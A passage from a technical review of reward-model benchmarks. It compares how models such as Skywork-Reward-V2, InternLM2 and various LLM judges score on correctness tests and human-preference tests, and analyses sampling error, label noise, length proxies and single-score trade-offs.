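Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 70.6%. The two were built on different language models, which may explain the gap, but the gap is large enough that an independent check on fresh votes would be worthwhile. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a similar score for the Llama-based model, 79.6%, on what appears to be the Chinese part of PPE. Those votes also come from the public test, so this result does not rule out leakage.

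### RMB and labels from a language model

RMB, a benchmark from 2024, has about 3,000 sets of two or more answers in two categories, helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers often use it to measure agreement with human preferences, but its labels came from GPT-4, not human votes, according to *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, a guide to such benchmarks (Wang, 2025). An RMB score therefore shows how often a reward model agrees with GPT-4 and does not directly measure how divided people are.

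Wang argues that these labels favour models related to GPT-4 and reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. As evidence, he notes that GPT-4o ranked first in the original results and that the best conventional reward model, Starling-RM-34B, was trained on GPT-4 labels. But both models also did well on human votes, which weakens this evidence. On PPE Human Preference, GPT-4o was the best single judge and Starling-RM-34B came third among the trained reward models.

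GPT-4o also lost its lead on RMB. On the items that require picking the best of several answers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 63.9% on helpfulness and 68.2% on harmlessness. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.3% and 82.8%. A reward model from outside the GPT-4 family can thus match GPT-4's labels better than GPT-4o does. This does not show that the Skywork model is closer to human judgment, because language models also labelled much of its training data. Testing that would require human votes on the same answers.

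### RMGAP: correct answers in different styles

A test can exclude differences of taste by using prompts that indicate what kind of answer the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The 225 reasoning items come from MATH500 and from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

For each original prompt, language models wrote four answers in different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale, and any two of the four styles differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation that answer would suit best.

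One item is about the meaning of armed robbery. A terse, formal definition goes with a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

For the reasoning items, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct by comparing final results and running the code. Detecting errors therefore does not help a reward model, which has to judge how well an answer's style fits the request. RM-Bench tests nearly the reverse, since a reward model has to ignore style and find the correct answer.

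The table shows pairwise accuracy for some of the 24 model configurations in the paper:

| Model | Chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best scalar model | 73.1% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, scalar | 62.6% | 63.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers together | 72.2% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, marking each answer separately | 63.6% | 63.3% | 54.3% |

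The best scalar model scored about 7 points lower on reasoning than on chat or safety. It ranked the right answer above all three others on 42.0% of reasoning prompts and 56.1% of chat prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Seven of the eight scalar models had lower pairwise accuracy on reasoning than on chat, and the eighth was at chance on both.

Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and explanations of code allow less variation in style, so the differences between answers are harder to detect. But when Qwen3-235B, a general language model, ranked all four answers together, its accuracy on reasoning was less than 2 points below its accuracy on chat, so the differences in style must be large enough for a model to detect when it can compare the answers directly.

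When the same model gave each answer a separate mark from 1 to 10, the gap grew to 9 points. Ties may explain part of that gap, because equal marks count as errors and similar answers are more likely to get equal marks. Scalar models rarely produce exact ties, so their gap needs another explanation. They also score each answer without seeing the others, which could make small differences in style harder to take into account.

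Another possible explanation is that training on correctness teaches reward models to ignore style in mathematics. InternLM2-7B-Reward is a counterexample. It came first on RewardMATH and had the highest mathematics score on RM-Bench in 2024, yet its accuracy on RMGAP was only 1.4 points lower on reasoning than on chat. However, this is only one model, and the RMGAP paper does not separate mathematics from programming.

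Wrong labels might explain some of the low scores on RMGAP. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality checks, and people inspected only a random 20% of the items. A person might reasonably prefer a different answer from the one the model wrote the prompt for. Disagreement among voters cannot explain the low scores, because the labels don't come from votes.

The paraphrases give evidence of the models' weakness that does not depend on the labels. A model should rank the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request. Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time when it ranked the answers together, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time. Some of the changes in order may only involve answers that suit the request badly, so they do not always affect which answer comes first.

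### Personalized RewardBench: the wishes of one user

People can want different things when they ask the same question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests reward models against the preferences of individual users. It has 2,830 questions, one per user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. The questions come from the LaMP-QA data set, which also contains each user's earlier questions and a list of points, usually about five, that the user wants the answer to cover.

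For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers the points on the user's list and one that deliberately avoids them. The answer that covers them is labelled as preferred. Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and rated them from 1 to 5. On coverage of the user's points, the preferred answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three subject areas, and the others between 1.44 and 1.49.

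The two kinds of answer were meant to be equally good in other respects, but they are not exactly equal. In society and culture, for example, the favoured answers had an average helpfulness rating of 4.97, compared with 4.30 for the others. A reward model could therefore gain some accuracy by scoring the generally more helpful answer higher.

Gemini-3-Flash also had the highest accuracy as a judge, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. InternLM2-7B-Reward, the best scalar model on society, scored 75.0% there. In these main tests, the reward models received only the question and the answers. Ma and colleagues left out information about the user because standard reward models are not trained to use it.

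The scores are above chance because many users want what most people would want, such as practical advice. Style may also help, since simple classifiers that Ma and colleagues trained on features such as sentence length and the frequency of common function words reached 61% to 65%. However, rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six scalar models by at most 2.1 points, so those models probably do not rely much on exact phrasing.

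Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the user's history and the list of points. The labels are therefore clear to a reader who knows what the user wants, and most errors in the main tests come from missing information. The near-perfect scores are less impressive because the same model had written the answers from the same lists.

In practice, a reward model would have to infer those wishes from the user's history. When Ma and colleagues added the history to the input, accuracy fell. When they trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes and supplied that list instead, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level reached without any information about the user. The history therefore contained useful information that the reward models could not extract on their own. This failure is a weakness of the models, because the label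 depends on only one person's wishes.

No two annotators rated the same answer, so the ratings cannot show how often people agree with one another. The paper's 97.5% agreement rate is between the annotators and a language-model judge that had the user's list.

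## The same reward models on both kinds of test

Several papers score the same reward models on correctness tests and on preference tests. Models that do well on one kind usually do well on the other, but there are large exceptions, and some of the best-known ones do not involve human preference.

### Mathematics and human votes on PPE

Frick and colleagues ran nine trained reward models and three general language models on both halves of PPE. The general models acted as judges under two sets of instructions, one from the Arena-Hard benchmark and one from AlpacaEval. The table shows some of the results, and its last column covers only the votes on mathematics prompts.

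| Scorer | MATH pairs | All votes | Votes on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 86% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard instructions | 81% | 66.5% | 70.2% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard instructions | 73% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 64.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
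| Llama-3.1-70B, AlpacaEval instructions | 66% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval instructions | 64% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 63% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 56.6% | 55.8% |

Across the nine trained reward models, the correlation between accuracy on MATH and accuracy on all votes is 0.90. Each extra point on MATH goes with about 0.6 more points on votes. Without the best model, Athene-RM-70B, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the correlation falls to 0.65. The correlation doesn't show that improving a model's mathematics would improve its agreement with voters, because a developer with a better base model and cleaner data will tend to get higher scores on both tests even if neither skill helps the other.

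The judges allow a cleaner comparison because each model appears twice, with only its instructions changed. Switching from the AlpacaEval instructions to the Arena-Hard ones raised accuracy on MATH by 23 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17 for GPT-4o-mini and 7 for Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy in predicting which mathematical answer people voted for rose by 5.1, 6.5 and 3.8 points. Across all votes, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for Claude and 3.7 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 1.0 for Llama. For all three models, the gain was largest on MATH, where answers are verified, smaller on votes about mathematics, and small or absent on votes overall.

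Part of the reason is that only 16% of the votes are on mathematics prompts. If a reward model predicted 10% more of the mathematics votes correctly and no more of the others, its overall accuracy would rise by only 1.6 points. Assuming ties are equally common on all subjects, Claude's gain on mathematics prompts accounts for about 0.8 points of its 2.0-point overall gain. Llama's gain on mathematics prompts should have added 0.6 points, so it must have become almost 2 points less accurate on the other prompts.

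Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the kind of label. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 10 points higher than Claude with the AlpacaEval instructions at detecting wrong solutions on MATH, but 3 points lower at predicting people's votes overall and 5 points lower on votes about mathematics.

### Reversals between correctness tests

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 show larger reversals, but these are between two correctness tests in different domains. The chat part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects false statements, and the Focus part of RewardBench 2 tests whether it detects an answer to the wrong question.

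These are some of the RM-Bench scores that Liu and colleagues reported in 2024:

| Model | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.4% | 61.7% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 61.9% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 52.3% | 78.6% |

InternLM2-7B-Reward had the highest mathematics score of the 20 models in the paper's main table, and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest chat score but barely beat chance in mathematics. Across all 20 models, the correlation between mathematics and chat scores is −0.09, or 0.14 without SOLAR, so one score barely predicts the other. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the table lists only the models with the highest overall averages and so leaves out those that are bad at everything.

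Style may explain some of SOLAR's lead in chat. Right and wrong answers differ more in length in chat than in mathematics. Detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, and with formatting the averages are 489 and 423. A scorer that favours shorter answers, as SOLAR appears to, would get some of these pairs right on length alone. InternLM2-7B-Reward favours longer answers, which would lower its score on the same pairs.

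Human votes confirm that the chat part of RM-Bench measures something other than preference. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored almost 10 points higher than InternLM2-7B-Reward there, but 3 points lower on PPE's human votes. The OffsetBias model was trained on data meant to counter the biases of automatic judges. Arena voters tend to choose the longer answer, so a model that has learned to ignore length could score lower on their votes.

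On RewardBench 2, the reversal is between general language models and trained reward models. Malik and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

| Model | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 97.6% |

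Of the 21 models in the paper's main table, the two Gemini models score highest in mathematics and lowest on Focus. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, has the second-highest Focus score and one of the lowest mathematics scores. A reward model can do well on Focus without solving anything, and a small model with suitable training can evidently outscore a much stronger reasoner there.

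### Newer models

*Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, reports PPE Human Preference and PPE Correctness scores for 21 models. PPE Correctness covers more than mathematics, averaging scores on MATH, general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming and following precise instructions.

The researchers took FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an older scalar reward model, and replaced the layer that produces its score, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. The new layer refines random noise into a score. The researchers run it 32 times to get a spread of scores, then average them. They trained one version, DRM-Multi-8B, on 569,000 samples rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and another, DRM-Pref-8B, on 273,000 preference pairs.

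The table compares these and other models. The scores in the first three rows come from that paper, and those in the last two come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Comparison | PPE Human Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX to DRM-Multi-8B | 63.1% to 62.5% (−0.6) | 61.1% to 63.8% (+2.7) |
| FsfairX to DRM-Pref-8B | 63.1% to 63.0% (−0.1) | 61.1% to 62.5% (+1.4) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B to DRM-Multi-8B | 60.6% to 62.5% (+1.9) | 61.4% to 63.8% (+2.4) |
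| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% to 77.3% (+15.1) | 62.5% to 83.4% (+20.9) |
| GPT-4o to J1-Llama-70B | 67.7% to 66.3% (−1.4) | 67.1% to 72.9% (+5.8) |

Compared with FsfairX, both new models scored higher on correctness but not on votes. Compared with ArmoRM, which shares its training data, DRM-Multi-8B scored about 2 points higher on both. Whether DRM-Multi-8B appears to improve only on correctness or on both measures therefore depends on the baseline.

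These differences are also small compared with the disagreements between papers. Starling-RM-34B scored 57.5% on PPE Correctness according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues and 60.3% according to *Diffusion Reward Models*. On human votes, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 56.6% in the original PPE paper and 60.3% in the Skywork paper. A scalar reward model should give the same answer the same score every time, so these gaps probably come from how the researchers formatted the input, ran the model or calculated the result. FsfairX's two scores match those Liu, Zeng and colleagues published a year earlier, so a difference in set-up could account for the whole 2.7-point gain over FsfairX.

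The Skywork gain is far too large for that explanation. Both models have eight billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1 family. The newer model's gain on votes was 72% as large as its gain on correctness. This may not mean it improved less on preference, because disagreement among voters limits how high the vote score can go. If the limit were 100%, the newer model would have closed 40% of the gap between the older model's vote score and the limit, compared with 56% for correctness. If the limit were 84%, it would have closed 69% of the gap on votes. As with the newer model's other scores, the gain could also partly reflect training on the test's own votes.

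In the last row of the table, the ranking of two models reverses between correctness and preference. J1-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason before judging, beat GPT-4o by almost 6 points on correctness but fell slightly behind it on votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports a larger reversal, in which DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model, beat Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B on votes (64.7% to 59.2%) but trailed it on correctness (59.8% to 64.1%).

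The Skywork-Reward-V2 series also allows a comparison with mathematics alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained seven models on the same 26 million pairs, using base models of different sizes from two families:

| Base model | RewardBench 2 mathematics | PPE Human Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 70.6% |
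| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.6% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 77.3% |

Within each family, larger models score higher on both tests. Across families, the two scores are less closely related. The two largest models differ by one item out of 183 in mathematics but by 6.7 points on votes. Among the smallest models, the Qwen model scores 12 points higher in mathematics but 1.3 points lower on votes. Since the training data was the same, these differences must come from the base models. For these models, the mathematics score is therefore only a rough guide to how well they predict votes.

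### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a reward model's accuracy is $p$ on $n$ independent items, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.6% on the 183 mathematics items in RewardBench 2. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.776 \times 0.224 / 183}$, or 0.031, so the 95% confidence interval is 6.0 points either way, from about 72% to 84%. The model scored 77.3% on human votes. If all 16,038 votes counted, the interval would be 0.6 points either way. Ties are excluded from accuracy, so fewer votes count, but even if a third were ties, the interval would be only 0.8 points either way.

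The formula can give too narrow an interval when a test uses each problem several times. PPE has five pairs per MATH problem, or about 2,560 pairs from 512 problems. If the pairs were independent, Athene-RM-70B's 79% would have an interval of 1.6 points either way. If a model always got all five pairs right or all five wrong, the test would in effect have only 512 items, and the interval would be 3.5 points either way. The actual interval is between these two. By the same reasoning, SOLAR's 78.6% on the 129 chat items in RM-Bench could be off by as much as 7 points.

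The large reversals remain after accounting for this uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the Skywork model by 12 points in mathematics, with a 95% margin of error of about ±7.5 points. SOLAR leads InternLM2-7B-Reward by 17 points in chat, with a margin of at most ±11. The two smallest Skywork models differ by 12 points in mathematics, which only just exceeds the margin of ±9.7.

The 183 mathematics items are too few to detect small improvements reliably. If a new training method raised accuracy by 3 points on both mathematics and votes, the improvement on votes would be clear, but the improvement on mathematics would be well within the noise, and the measured score might even fall. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the method helps with preference but not with mathematics. Narrowing the mathematics interval to 1 point either way would take about 6,700 items.

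When two reward models take the same test, counting only the items on which they disagree gives a better comparison than the formula does. Suppose the newer model gets seven more of the 183 items right, a gain of 3.8 points. If it corrected seven of the older model's mistakes and made no new ones, the gain is probably real, because seven disagreements would all favour the same model by chance only one time in 64. If it corrected 17 mistakes and made ten new ones, the net gain is still seven, but a difference at least that large would often arise by chance. A leaderboard that reports only total scores doesn't show which of these happened.

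### Differences between the models

A larger test would reduce the sampling error but would not explain why one model scores higher than another, because the models on a leaderboard usually differ in size, base model, training data and training method at once. Size alone does not reliably predict accuracy. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 65% on the MATH pairs in PPE, 8 points below InternLM2-7B-Reward, despite being almost fifty times larger. We can't tell from this comparison whether InternLM2's advantage comes from its data, its base model or something else.

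Reward models may also differ in how much of each kind of test was in their training data. One model could then score higher on a math test and another on a preference test because each had trained on more of the test where it did better.

Many reward models on a leaderboard are closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The nine trained reward models used to calculate the 0.90 correlation on PPE include two each from Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork, so they amount to about six separate attempts at building a reward model.

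## Theoretical reasons why gains can differ

Models on a leaderboard differ in too many ways for their scores to show why gains in mathematics and preference accuracy differ. Theory suggests three possible causes, each with a different pattern. Random errors in the preference labels would shrink a gain in the preference score but would not turn it into a loss. If finding a mathematical mistake takes computation that a reward model doesn't perform, adding that computation would raise the mathematics score and barely change the preference score. If a single score has to reflect conflicting wishes, improving it on mathematics could lower preference accuracy.

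### Random errors in the labels

Suppose a reward model ranks the truly better answer first on a share $a$ of pairs, and a random share $e$ of the test's labels is wrong. The model's choice matches the label if both are right, which happens on $a(1-e)$ of pairs, or if both are wrong, which happens on $(1-a)e$. Its measured accuracy $m$ is the sum:

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical version of this formula, in which false positives and false negatives can have different rates.

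If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, an increase in true accuracy from 70% to 80% raises measured accuracy from 69.2% to 78.8%, or 9.6 points. If 30% are wrong, the same improvement raises measured accuracy from 58% to 62%, only 4 points. A perfect reward model scores $1-e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels, which is 98% on the first test and 70% on the second.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that this ceiling holds for classifiers in general, and that a classifier that reaches it predicts every true label correctly. A test with random errors in its labels can therefore still identify the best model. The proof assumes that right labels outnumber wrong ones and that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

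Noise also makes each test item less informative. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item and found that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. For a reward model with a true accuracy of 75%, the formula above gives about 1.1 noisy items per clean item when 2% of labels are wrong and 8 when 30% are. At the higher rate, the 16,038 Arena votes in PPE would still be worth about 2,000 clean items if all of them counted, compared with 183 mathematics items in RewardBench 2. Random noise would make gains on the votes look smaller, but a test this large could still detect them.

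Researchers who know the label error rate $e$ can calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy $m$ as $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. At a 30% error rate, however, this correction turns each point of error in the measured score into 2.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can bias the comparison if the labels have different error rates for each model.

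The share of wrong preference labels varies widely between data sets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect labels, on five reward-model training sets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 47.8% of those in SHP, although people labelled both. These rates are rough because a flagged label may reflect an unusual taste rather than an error. If a random 47.8% of a test's labels were wrong, a true accuracy gain of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 0.4 points.

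It isn't clear what a wrong label is in matters of taste. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes accuracy against an unobserved true label from agreement with human labels. The known answer supplies the true label in mathematics. In conversation, one can treat the majority's choice as true, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which researchers doubt that every item has a single correct label.

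Label errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, as Pan and colleagues point out. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong on the clearer half of a test's pairs, and voters split evenly on the other half. The average error rate is 30%, so the formula reduces a true gain of 10 points to a measured gain of 4. But the measured gain would be 8 points if the model improved only on the clearer pairs, and zero if it improved only on the evenly split ones.

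PPE's results allow a rough check of whether random noise explains the difference in gains. A change of instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 23 points on the MATH pairs but by only 5.1 points on votes about mathematics. If the true gain was 23 points on both, random errors must have shrunk it to 22% of its size on the votes, which would require 39% of their labels to be wrong. No model could then be expected to score above 61% on the votes, yet Claude scored 71.8%. Random noise alone therefore cannot explain the difference, and the true gains probably differed too. Many Arena pairs may contain two right solutions or two wrong ones, and better checking helps little in choosing between those.

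Random errors in training labels do less lasting damage, because they can average out. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight possible inputs, whose labels are wrong a quarter of the time. A classifier trained to fit eight samples perfectly also learns the errors and gets 75% of the true labels right, while one trained on 32 samples gets them all right. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random sampling changed 33.6% of 300,000 training labels, and the scaling trend kept the same form but fit the data slightly less closely.

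### Systematic errors in the labels

The formula fails when the wrong labels follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, notes that if 80% of the winning answers are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

Suppose that in 70 of 100 pairs voters choose the answer with the better content, and in the other 30 they choose the worse answer because it is longer. A reward model that judges content correctly 80% of the time in both groups matches 56 of the 70 votes and 6 of the 30, for a score of 62%. Now suppose it learns to recognize the 30 pairs where length will win, and picks the longer answer there. It matches 56 votes in the first group and all 30 in the second, so its score rises to 86%, but its accuracy on content falls from 80% to 56%.

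The new score is well above the 70% ceiling for random errors. A score above $1-e$ on a large test can therefore indicate that a model has learned the labellers' habits. Lam and Stork derive only upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the classifier's errors are related to the labeller's in this way.

A reward model that learns to score longer answers higher could become more accurate on votes without any change in its accuracy on mathematics, because length helps predict the Arena votes in PPE but not which of its MATH solutions is right. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the purpose of the test, since the model would predict votes better even if it judged the content of answers no better.

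### Mistakes that take computation to find

A solution might state that 17 × 24 = 398 and then reason correctly from that result. The correct product is 408, but a reader has to multiply to find the mistake. By contrast, a reader can tell from the text alone that a reply to a grieving user is curt or that a restaurant list is for the wrong city. A scalar reward model outputs its score without writing any working, so it must do the multiplication internally to catch the error.

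An appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that Bradley-Terry reward models usually fail to learn how much each quality of an answer should count. It describes an answer by a list of qualities $\mathbf{z}$, such as factual accuracy, politeness and length, and gives their importance as a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$. Ideally, the model's score approximates the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$. But a preference label records only which answer won, so the model has to infer the weights from patterns across the data. If most winning answers happen to be detailed, detail can gain weight even where it is irrelevant. According to the appendix, judging correctness in mathematics requires symbolic checking, so the model relies instead on proxies such as how detailed the solution is.

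A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how such a proxy can gain weight even when the labels are not biased towards it. In the simulation, preference depends only on content, but a hidden factor makes better answers longer. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. Linear regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53.

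The size of this effect depends on how hard the content is to see. Let content $C$ and length $L$ each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, let preference equal $2C$, and let the model see $C$ with added noise of variance $s^2$. The regression weight on length is

$$w_L = \frac{2\rho s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}.$$

Without noise, the weight on the proxy is 0 and the weight on content is 2. When the proxy and content have a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the proxy rises to 0.57 at a noise variance $s^2$ of 1 and to 0.84 at a variance of 4, while the weight on content falls to 0.86 and then to 0.32. If a reward model measures mathematical correctness less accurately than tone or relevance, it will rely more on proxies in mathematics.

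The appendix, written by developers of a rival, generative type of reward model, supports its claim about mathematics with citations rather than an experiment. The Bradley-Terry loss could also train a model that checked every step, so a more relevant limit is how much a model can compute without writing anything down.

Some experiments fit the argument. Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily. There was no clear separation in chat either, where the wrong replies contain factual errors, so mistakes in conversation can also be hard to see. The scores separated clearly only in safety, where the text plainly shows that one reply refuses a harmful request and the other complies. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on process reward models, describes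 a similar bias within solutions, where longer steps get higher scores regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

Other results count against a strong version of the argument. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model's score stayed level through two correct steps of a solution and dropped sharply at the third, which was wrong. The model located the mistake without writing any reasoning. One example is weak evidence, but the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also did about as well as Claude Opus 4 on the mathematics in RewardBench 2.

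If lack of computation is what mainly limits reward models' accuracy in mathematics, letting them reason in writing before they judge an answer should help more there than in predicting human preference votes. Similar gains on both would be evidence against this explanation, as would a scalar model that matched reasoning models on new and harder problems.

### Altering the problem or the solution

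Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input to mathematics reward models to see what the models respond to. They removed the problem, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

In tests with a small process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-1.5B, removing the problem generally changed the scores least. Cutting the second half of the solution often changed them more than cutting the first half, and of the cuts, leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the problem had a larger effect than any other change to the problem, including replacing it with a different one. This is hard to explain, since a different problem usually has different numbers too.

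A change in scores matters only if it changes which solution ranks highest, so Xu and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model generated eight solutions to each problem. The table shows the accuracy of the selected solutions, averaged over four mathematics test sets, for an outcome reward model and a process reward model built on Llama 3.1.

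| Input to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Full problem and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Problem removed | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of solution removed | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of solution removed | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Problem swapped for another | 24.0% | 23.2% |

With the outcome reward model, removing the problem eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained, though Xu and colleagues call the effect minor. The effect looks smaller with a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, where accuracy with 16 candidates fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%, but selection had added just 2.1 points there to begin with.

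Pairing each solution with a different problem eliminated the entire gain, even though the solutions were just as detailed as before. The reward models must therefore be responding to the match between problem and solution, not only to the level of detail.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem, but removing the problem is a weak test of this. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers and states what it is solving for, so even a model that checked all the algebra could do much of that checking without the problem. Checking coherence can also involve computation, such as finding that x = 4 doesn't follow from 3x = 15. A better test would change one number within a solution, so that only recalculation could reveal the mistake.

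The study also does not show whether Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences rely on detail. Its reward models had learned to estimate whether a solution is correct, and training on votes would do less to teach a model this.

### One score for several qualities

A scalar reward model has to combine correctness, clarity, brevity and taste into one number, although their importance varies with the prompt and the person. Suppose it scores each answer as $wc + (1-w)s$, where $c$ is a mark for correctness and $s$ is a mark for appeal, both between 0 and 1.

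In a mathematics pair, the correct solution is terse ($c = 1.0$, $s = 0.1$), while the wrong one reads well but has one bad step ($c = 0.6$, $s = 0.9$). In a chat pair, the voter chose a warm but less precise reply ($c = 0.6$, $s = 0.8$) over a precise but stiff one ($c = 0.9$, $s = 0.4$).

| Weight on correctness, $w$ | Mathematics: right / wrong | Chat: stiff / warm | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
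| 0.5 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.70 | Chat only |
| 0.6 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.68 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.66 | Mathematics only |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 corrects the ranking of the mathematics pair but makes the ranking of the chat pair wrong. No fixed weight gets both right, because the mathematics pair is ranked correctly only above 0.67 and the chat pair only below 0.57. With other marks, the two ranges could overlap, so one weight could work for both. On a real test, a higher weight would correct some pairs and make others wrong, and the net change in accuracy would depend on how many of each the test contains.

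However, a reward model receives the prompt as input and can change the weights to suit it. A weight of 0.7 for mathematics and 0.5 for chat would match both labels. The appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats the weights as dependent on context and describes ways to make them explicit. Developers can supply the criteria and weights as input, which suits tasks with clear rules but works poorly for open-ended dialogue. Alternatively, a generative model can identify in its critique which qualities matter in each case.

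Two other systems set criteria by task. *PaTaRM* (2025) adapts its rubrics to the task, and its mathematics rubrics cover the correctness of the final answer and the logic of the solution. For mathematics, *RM-OPD* (2026) instructs the judge to solve the problem first and to treat the final answer as decisive, however polished or long the derivation. If such instructions raise accuracy in mathematics, the gain could come from the extra computation as well as from the change in the criteria's weights.

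The prompt doesn't reveal who wrote it, so a reward model still can't determine which of several tastes the voter has. In the scores, these differences in taste look much like random label noise. Information about the user can reduce this apparent noise, as it did for Gemini-3-Flash on Personalized RewardBench.

PPE contains one small example of the predicted trade-off. When new instructions made Llama-3.1-70B better at mathematics, its agreement with voters fell slightly. The other two judges improved on both, so a judge can get better at mathematics without agreeing less with voters.

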